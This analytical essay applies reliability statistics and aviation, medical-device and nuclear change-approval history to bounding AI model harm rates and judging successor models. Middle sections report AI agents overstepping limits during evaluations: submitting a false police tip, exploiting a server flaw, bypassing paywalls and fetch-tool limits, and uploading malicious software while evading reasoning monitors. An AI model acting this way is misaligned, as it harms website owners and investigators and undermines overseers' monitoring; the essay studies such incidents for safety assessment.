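Suppose that each use of a model causes a certain harm with probability p, independently of every other use. The chance of n uses in a row without the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a clean record unlikely, so statisticians look for the value at which a clean record of this length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

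p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a harm's rate after n uses without that harm is 3/n. The bound is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 uses and 3 in a million after a million uses. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule changes only slightly if the record contains a few failures. With one failure in n uses, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. Language models need this extension for most kinds of failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that earlier methods of this kind covered nuclear protection systems and similar equipment, whose records contain no failures, whereas AI systems do fail in operation.

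### The limits of failure-free operation

A clean record proves little when the required failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

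Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for at least another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. The standard for civil aircraft at the time was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, so an observer with no prior opinion would need a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

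Such standards are strict because of the scale of use. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, a US research organisation. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. According to slides by Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

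Testing for more common harms takes far less driving. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car does no worse. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, is the self-driving company Waymo's record of its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It lists no reported injuries and two collisions serious enough to compare with a national crash database. By the rule of three, the true injury rate could still be as high as 300 per 100 million miles, about four times the human rate, and the death rate could be about 275 times the human one.

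Language models accumulate use much faster than aircraft or cars. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so at two sessions each they would have had a billion sessions in one week. If none of those sessions caused a certain harm, the bound would be 3 in a billion sessions. That is low enough for many purposes, but not for catastrophes. To show from operation alone that its system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

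### Harms that nobody notices

Unlike car crashes, many harms from language models leave no obvious trace. If a chatbot helps someone plan a fraud, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, and the developer may never hear about the fraud.

Let d be the probability that the developer notices a given case. Noticed cases then occur at a rate of pd per use, and the rule of three applies to that rate. The bound on the true rate is therefore

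p ≤ 3/(nd).

If no harm is observed in a billion sessions, but each case had only a 1% chance of being noticed, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 3 in 10 million sessions. That is 100 times higher than it would be with perfect detection, and it allows for about 300 actual cases. The chance that all 300 would go unnoticed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Incidents can go unreported for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed one on 9 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it occurred on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched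 the description, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

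The false tip was one of several kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on real websites. They also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching webpages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

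These events happened during Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use. A developer can normally keep and search complete records of that work, so detection should be easier than in private use by millions of customers. But the events were minor, and minor events may take longer to attract attention, so the delay in detecting them is not a good estimate of the delay for serious harms.

A delay in detecting harm matters more when models are replaced quickly. If a harm takes two months to come to light, the most recent two months of use provide almost no evidence about it. Gemini 4 Argon was in the Gemini app for about seven weeks, so its record on that harm would have been clean however often the harm had occurred.

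### Estimating the chance of detection

The bound depends on d, which developers seldom know. They can estimate it by planting known cases among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitors find. If the monitors find all 300 of 300 planted cases, the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. But the planted cases have to resemble real ones, which is difficult to arrange for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

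Real incidents can also serve as a check, but there are usually too few of them. In its second, wider search for cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, but with only four cases, the detection rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. These incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic knew about them before the search began.

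The detection rate may also be lowest for the worst cases. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, including ones that read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The reasoning monitors would have missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A value of d measured on ordinary misbehaviour would therefore have been too high for this case. Another kind of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours in Anthropic's tests, so a developer should estimate d for all its monitors together and separately for each type of harm.

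### When uses are not independent

The rule of three treats a billion sessions as a billion separate trials with the same chance of harm, which is a poor description of how people use language models.

Many sessions repeat one another. If 10 million customers each run the same kind of task 100 times, and the model either handles a customer's task safely every time or fails every time, the billion sessions contain only 10 million independent trials, and the bound is 100 times weaker. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that assessors can do without the assumption. Without it, an assessor has to judge how strongly the uses might be related, which is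 hard for a new product.

Attackers create a more serious problem because they learn. A model might go through a billion sessions without giving usable help with a nerve agent until someone discovers a jailbreak. That person can reuse and share it, so the rate of harm may jump overnight even though the model has not changed. The earlier record measures how hard the jailbreak was to find but gives almost no information about what happens afterwards.

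Some harms are also possible in only a small fraction of sessions. Suppose that a billion sessions include 200 serious attempts to get help with such a weapon, all of which fail. The relevant n is 200, so the bound on the success rate of a serious attempt is 3/200, or 1.5%. The other 999,999,800 sessions help only in estimating how common serious attempts are, and attempts could become more common if the model became known for its skill in chemistry.

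A similar difficulty affects claims about a model's own conduct. A model might misuse power only when it has wide permissions and little apparent chance of being caught. Millions of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets would not test for this, because the model would never have had the opportunity.

Finally, the pattern of use changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in. Their example is operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from testing in another. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure probability changes over time, testers must estimate it at each moment of interest, which requires even more testing than estimating a constant probability.

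An assistant that does one job for a fixed group of employees is easier to assess from its record than a general chatbot. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) draws the same contrast between a self-moving crane in a factory and a self-driving car for the public. The crane's surroundings are simpler and there is less pressure to change its design quickly, so its past operation is a better guide to its future.

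### What passes to a successor

A new version has no deployment record on the day it is released, so n = 0 and the rule of three gives no bound on its rate of harm. To use the old version's record as evidence, the developer has to argue that the two versions are alike in the ways that matter for the harm.

Adding up the sessions of successive versions limits only their average rate of harm. Suppose ten versions each ran for 100 million sessions without a noticed harm, and the developer would have noticed every case. The pooled bound on the average rate is 3 in a billion sessions, but the bound for any single version is 3 in 100 million, ten times higher. The pooled record proves nothing about an eleventh version without further assumptions.

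Engineers have long relied on experience with similar products, but this is difficult with software. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software products or for the processes that produce them. Making a beam slightly thicker usually changes a mechanical structure's behavior only slightly, but a small change to a program can have a large effect, as the line-sized changes to Grok's instructions did.

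They also considered an argument from the developer's track record. Suppose that a development method has produced n safe products out of n, and that the observer had no prior opinion about the method. The expected chance that the next product will be safe is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten safe releases, the probability that the eleventh is also safe would be 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it is not. The calculation assumes that each release is an independent trial of the same method, which Littlewood and Strigini considered optimistic. That assumption is even more optimistic for an AI developer that changes its training between releases.

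This also applies to updates that fix a known problem, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much a bad fix can increase failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by the fix. They accepted that a series of small improvements could in principle lead to very high reliability, provided that each version stays in service long enough to produce a convincing record. Gaps of 14 to 17 working days between releases leave little time for that.

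Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear and get removed first. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

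Work on self-driving cars has reached a similar conclusion about new versions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses statistical models that predict a new version's reliability from the trend over earlier versions. Reliability does not always improve from one version to the next, so these predictions are not enough by themselves, and each version needs some road testing.

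### Confidence that the new system is no worse

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turned the idea of a "thought-to-be-better" replacement into mathematics. Let a be the old system's failure rate, which the assessor knows, and let v be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

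va + (1 − v).

The second term is large because a system that turns out to be worse might fail every time. With 99% confidence that the new system is no worse, this bound is slightly above 1%, however good the old system was. Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse can claim only the old rate, not an improvement on it.

The result is deliberately pessimistic, since few people would expect a 1% chance of being worse to mean a 1% chance of failing every time. But it shows what the developer has to supply. Besides an argument that the update is probably no worse, it needs evidence about how bad the update could be if that argument is wrong. Let b be the highest rate in the bad case. The bound then becomes

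va + (1 − v)b.

Littlewood and colleagues had in mind cases where the job and surroundings stay the same, such as a new shutdown system for an existing nuclear power plant. An update to a language model often gives users new abilities, and they start using the model for new tasks. A value of v that covers only the model's behaviour on old tasks would then be too high.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

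Bayesian inference starts from prior probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. To use it for a failure rate, an assessor would normally have to give a probability for every possible value of the rate, and nobody can justify that much detail for a complex piece of software. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

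For a statement of this kind, the worst distribution has just two possible rates. Let y be the claimed limit, α the doubt about it, and n the number of failure-free trials. The method puts probability 1 − α on the rate y and probability α on a higher rate z. After the trials, the expected failure rate is at most

[(1 − α)y(1 − y)ⁿ + αz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − α)(1 − y)ⁿ + α(1 − z)ⁿ],

with z chosen to make the result as large as possible. A system that fails every time would not survive a single trial, so z cannot stay at 1 once testing begins. The most damaging value is a little above 1/n, which is high enough to matter and low enough to have a good chance of producing a clean record.

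With y at 1 in 10,000 and α at 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Failure-free trials | Expected failure rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 0.0104% |

The first hundred trials cut the bound about two hundredfold because they rule out the systems that fail constantly. Trials beyond the first thousand lower it little further, because the assessor has claimed only that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, and the method doesn't assume that it is any lower.

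Prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, if it is justified. Bishop and colleagues report that with 90% prior confidence that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than the target, the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation fall to 69 million. It is less clear that anyone could justify that confidence before the car has driven. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe that conclusion before testing begins.

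Littlewood and colleagues proved that a developer is too optimistic if it uses all its beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one and then adds the new test results. This is so even if the developer is certain that the new system is no worse, which makes the approach look cautious.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the old system fails once in a million uses and a 10% chance that it fails once in ten. The new system then passes 1,000 trials. If it had the same two possible failure rates, the trials would rule out the higher one almost completely, leaving an expected rate of about 1 in a million. But the update may have improved a bad system from one failure in ten to one in a thousand. The new system would then still be no worse than the old one, and it would have a 37% chance of passing all the trials. Allowing for this possibility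 raises the expected rate to about 40 in a million, because a partial improvement can make a fault harder to find without making it harmless.

### A worked illustration

The following figures are invented, apart from the first, which comes from the earlier example of a billion sessions with a 1% chance of noticing each harm. The old model's rate is at most 3 in 10 million. The developer is 99% sure that the successor is no worse, and has evidence that its rate is at most 1 in 10,000 otherwise. The successor's expected rate is then at most

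0.99 × 0.0000003 + 0.01 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000013,

or about 1.3 in a million. The 1% doubt supplies 77% of this figure. The next table varies one assumption at a time and then adds a successor with an unfamiliar design.

| Case | Chance of being no worse | Highest rate otherwise | Expected rate per million, at most | Share due to the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 | 77% |
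| Old record ten times longer | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 97% |
| Half as much doubt | 99.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 63% |
| Tighter limit on the bad case | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Unfamiliar design | 70% | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | Over 99.9% |

Ten times as much experience with the old model lowers the bound by only about a fifth, while better evidence about how badly the successor could behave lowers it by more than two-thirds. For the unfamiliar design, the old model's record makes practically no difference, since even a perfect record would leave the bound at 3,000 per million.

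Strigini (2025) gives a more extreme example of the same point in a set of slides. If an assessor is 90% sure that a failure rate is 1 in 10 million but allows a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Some doubt is unavoidable because the analysis behind any safety claim may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where such analysis was badly wrong.

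*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) found a similar ceiling when a self-driving car moves to a new setting. Its numerical example held the new evidence at 200 failure-free scenarios and varied the amount from the old setting. With no old evidence, confidence that the car met its target was 0.844. With 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting, confidence rose to about 0.899 and levelled off because the prior beliefs limited it. For a given amount of old evidence, further experience in the new setting raised confidence most.

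Suppose the successor completes 100,000 uses without harm, and its developer would have noticed every case. Under the conservative method, the expected rate of harm in the original example falls from at most 1.3 in a million to about 0.34 in a million, and the doubt accounts for only about a tenth of the new rate. If the developer had only a 1% chance of noticing each harm, the same reduction would take 10 million uses, so a modest number of closely monitored uses can be worth as much as a far larger number that are barely monitored.

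The calculation simplifies in two ways. It treats the bound on the old model as certain, although the bound has only 95% confidence, and it takes the 99% as given. That figure would have to come from the review of changed assumptions, the repeated tests and the history of similar updates, not from a formula. Given how often ordinary fine-tuning has had unexpected effects, a reviewer could reasonably ask why the figure is not 95%. Using 95% would raise the bound to about 5.3 in a million.

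### Confidence for a limited period

On release day, a developer can claim that a model will probably cause no accident over a stated amount of future use, without having to prove that it will be safe for its whole life. Bishop and colleagues proposed this narrower claim in 2022. They use the term *confidence horizon* for the amount of use before the risk exceeds an accepted level. Each stretch of safe operation extends the horizon, which can justify more operation.

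*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights for a new aircraft, whereas Airbus's A320 series had already made over 62 million. The tests cannot justify confidence in that many flights, but they might justify confidence in the first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying. Experience from those six months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

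For an observer with no prior opinion, a 90% chance of no failure requires t₀/(t₀ + t) to be at least 0.9, so t can be no more than one-ninth of t₀. If a pilot has run for a million sessions without harm, this rough horizon is about 111,000 further sessions. A product with 10 million sessions a day would reach it in 16 minutes. After 50 clean days at that scale, the horizon would be between five and six days. Prior evidence of safety can make the horizon much longer.

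Bishop and colleagues show that a growing fleet reaches the end of the horizon in fewer days than a fleet of constant size, so a decision-maker can control the risk by limiting growth. Pilot programs that expand as experience accumulates apply this idea. The approach suits AI companies that run their models on their own servers, because they decide who gets access and can slow the expansion.

The argument from a clean record is strongest when the assessor has some reason to believe that the failure cannot happen. If the assessor gives that belief a probability of 80%, the chance of no failure stays at or above 80% however long the system operates. Nobody can believe this about mistakes in general, because every language model makes them. It may be reasonable to believe it about a specific harm that the model is too weak to cause, so an inability argument can make a short clean record more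 useful. A more capable successor may lose that support just as the number of users grows.

### What records show well

Operating records are good evidence about failures that are common and easy to see. If a chatbot gives a certain kind of wrong answer in 1 in 1,000 sessions, and the developer notices every case, a million sessions will contain about 1,000 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 6%. A successor can also quickly build its own record on problems like this, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, so the developer has less need to rely on the old model's record.

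Records also show how people try to misuse a model, which no laboratory test can fully predict. Blocked and failed attempts supply the count of serious attempts needed to bound successful attacks, and they give testers realistic prompts to try on the next version. This part of the record may apply to a successor better than the harm rate does, because it describes the users more than the model. The exception is a successor with new abilities, which may attract people who had no use for the old model.

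Near misses reveal safety problems before they cause accidents. Bishop and colleagues describe how research on self-driving cars distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading indicators, such as near misses and the number of times a human driver has to take over. For a language model, similar indicators might be the number of times a filter stopped a dangerous answer or a person had to interrupt an agent. A fall in these numbers could mean that the model is behaving better or that the filter is catching less.

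A deployment record can also document whether safeguards worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so staff can check every alarm. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In runs inside its sandbox software, which is meant to isolate a model from other systems, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach unauthorized outside resources. They did find several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

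Errors of this kind are worth finding even though nobody was harmed, because the developer can correct them before a more capable model arrives. If the next model keeps the same safeguard, part of that safeguard's record can carry over once the developer has checked that it still recognises the new model's behaviour, for instance by running it on planted cases written by that model. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap showed that a record of alarms cannot reveal a filter that has stopped working, so the developer also has to keep planting such cases after release.

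## How aviation, medical devices and nuclear power treat changes to approved designs

A developer that wants to use an old model's record as evidence for its successor has to show that the two are similar enough. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have faced the same problem for decades. Their usual solution is approval by similarity, in which the regulator relies on its approval of the original product and the maker supplies evidence mainly about what changed. In terms of the condition R₀ + Δ ≤ r, the regulator treats the original product's risk R₀ as settled and examines the increase Δ. This works if someone has established R₀ and the maker can find everything the change affects.

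The US versions of this approach differ in who judges the change:

| Product | Who decides that a change is small | What the maker can then skip | What prevents this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff | Fresh certification of unaffected parts, and sometimes compliance with newer rules | The old certification assumptions no longer hold |
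| Medical device | The manufacturer, for a change to its own cleared device; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for a claim that a new device matches an older one | Usually clinical trials | A new intended use, or new kinds of safety questions |
| Nuclear reactor | The operator | Prior review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Any one of eight criteria, or a change to the licence's technical specifications |

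### The changed product rule

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that changes the design can usually amend the certificate. The manufacturer needs a new one only if the change in design, power, thrust or weight calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance", according to *Changes requiring a new type certificate* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

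The FAA wrote its changed product rule because manufacturers were designing fewer completely new products and making more changes to existing ones, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). The current text, the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, by default requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the safety rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies, not those in force when the FAA first approved the aircraft.

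The manufacturer can use older rules if the FAA finds the change is not significant. It can also use them for parts the change does not affect, and where a newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. The last test closely resembles the definition of a novel system as one whose change breaks an assumption of the old safety case.

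The rule also guards against design drift, because the FAA has to consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones. If a design feature is so unusual that the existing rules don't cover it, the FAA writes special conditions that provide an equal level of safety.

In 2012 the FAA narrowed what the applicant has to prove by replacing "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule was never meant to require recertifying the whole product. The narrower requirement saves a lot of work but makes safety depend on identifying the affected areas correctly.

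### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient version of Airbus's A320. Boeing applied to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate. The new engines were larger, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose was steep relative to the oncoming air, the engines generated extra lift that tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down so that the aircraft would handle as the rules required.

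At first MCAS activated only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition, which left the software dependent on a single angle-of-attack sensor. It could also activate again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

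Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after expanding the system. In setting the rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail as MCAS would, but had not reproduced the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS or the alarms and conflicting displays that would accompany the failure. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

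The FAA's information about MCAS was also out of date. According to a 2020 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA that detailed the system's expansion. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not. The FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

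Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep the 737 MAX similar to its predecessor. Airlines wanted to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Under the exception for impractical rules, the FAA also let the MAX keep much of the older crew alerting design, although newer standards called for a system that helps pilots to prioritise warnings. Boeing had put the cost of full compliance at more than $10 billion, according to documents reported by The Seattle Times in 2019.

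The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to stop runaway tail movement and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

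An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. It also criticised the changed product process for examining changes separately and missing their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew. The House committee put more weight on production pressure, Boeing's concealment of information and the FAA's reliance on Boeing employees to do its checking. Both explanations fit the facts, but if the second is right, a better rule would not have been enough.

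Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of critical design features. The law also directed the FAA to work towards evaluating how changes affect the whole aircraft. As of August 2026, the regulation still covered only "the change and areas affected by the change".

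The rule already counted a change as significant when certification assumptions stopped being valid, and that test should have caught the problem. But the assumption that failed was about how pilots would react to a feature that grew during development. A developer could make the same mistake if it lists its assumptions at the start of a project and doesn't recheck them when the planned update changes.

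### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

US law divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the highest-risk class need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. For most medium-risk devices, the manufacturer instead shows under section 510(k) of the law that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The new device must also be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

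This comparison does not show that the predicate was safe. When Congress created the system in 1976, it allowed devices already on sale to serve as predicates, although the FDA had never assessed most of them. A newly cleared device could then become the predicate for the next. A device could also remain a valid predicate after its maker voluntarily withdrew it.

Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known example of what can go wrong. The metal ball rubs against the metal cup, which can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the predicates of one such implant, DePuy's ASR XL. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 15 femoral heads and sleeves (parts of the ball side of the joint) and 52 cup components. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal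 hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it and a related implant in August 2010, after about 93,000 had been sold worldwide. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. In 2016 the FDA began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

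Small differences had accumulated along the chain of predicate devices, as they can when an AI developer compares each release only with the one before it. A manufacturer could also cite several predicates at once, so a device that combined familiar parts could reach patients without a trial of that combination.

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) system. In 2011 the institute concluded that the process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, because it was designed to establish equivalence. It recommended replacing the process with one that combined evidence from before and after a device goes on sale. But it did not find that 510(k) devices were generally unsafe, and said the available information was too poor to settle the matter. The FDA kept the process and made more limited reforms.

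### Approving AI updates in advance

A manufacturer of AI-based medical software may want to retrain its model many times. Under the ordinary rules, it must make a new submission whenever a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and the tests they must pass.

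The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, published in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts. The first describes the intended modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they might affect one another. The manufacturer can release an update without a new submission only if the update follows the plan.

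Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to detect at least 92% of strokes in 2,000 scans kept out of training, and to fall no more than one percentage point below the original version's detection rate. If an update detects only 91%, the company can't release it under the plan. Detecting tumours as well would be a different use, so the company would need a new submission.

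When a manufacturer claims that another device is equivalent to a product with such a plan, the law also requires the FDA to compare that device with the version originally cleared, not with later versions updated under the plan. This prevents one kind of drift, in the same way as comparing every release of a language model with a fixed reference model.

The stroke software has one task, and experts can label the right answers in advance. A general-purpose model has many uses that its developer did not anticipate, so a plan would be much harder to write. The plan could still cover narrow updates, such as compressing the model within a tested format or adding languages, if the developer also tested for changes elsewhere.

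### How nuclear operators screen their own changes

Nuclear operators have more freedom than aircraft manufacturers to decide that a change is small. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its design and the accidents it must withstand. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the text of regulation 10 CFR 50.59, an operator can change the plant described in the report without prior approval if the technical specifications in its licence stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment if the change would:

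1. increase the frequency of an accident already analysed in the report by more than a minimal amount
2. do the same for the likelihood of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
3. do the same for the consequences of an analysed accident
4. do the same for the consequences of an analysed malfunction
5. make possible a different type of accident
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result
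7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the method of analysis used in the report.

The operator must write down why the change meets none of these criteria and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If the change needs an amendment, the NRC reviews it, gives public notice and offers an opportunity to request a hearing.

The fifth and sixth criteria deal with unfamiliar failures, however unlikely. The eighth deals with the method of calculation, because an operator that changed its plant and its method together might not notice that safety had declined. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, cites the staff's earlier position that comparing results from two different methods is not valid. The operator has to analyse the plant before and after the change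 with the same method. An AI developer that replaces its automated grader between two releases faces the same problem.

The rule dates from 1962. According to later NRC guidance, the Commission ordered a revision in 1998 that would allow minimal increases in risk. To define "minimal" for the consequences of an accident, the staff proposed a limit of 10% of the margin remaining between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline, along with a separate cap for each type of accident. If ten changes in a row each used the full 10%, they would leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original margin. According to an NRC advisory letter, nobody had properly justified the 10% figure, even though the staff and the industry both accepted it.

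### San Onofre

The rule's best-known failure was at the San Onofre plant in California. In 2010 and 2011, its operator, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators, in which thousands of tubes carry hot water from the reactor. The company concluded under 50.59 that it needed amendments only for a few related changes to the technical specifications, not for the generators themselves. On 31 January 2012, a tube leaked in one of the new generators. Inspectors then found that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other. The company retired the plant in June 2013.

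*Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, by Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) of the NRC, traced the tube wear to a design error. Conditions inside the generators were harsher than the designers had calculated, and the tubes vibrated. Nobody had recognised the error, so it did not appear in the company's evaluation. The reviewers defended 50.59, arguing that the rule decides who must approve a change, while separate quality controls are supposed to establish that the design works.

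The NRC's inspector general was more critical, finding that the agency had missed a chance to notice the design changes during a 2009 inspection, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. A former senior NRC official said that the company should have sought an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The company had also changed at least 14 methods of analysis without mentioning them in its screening.

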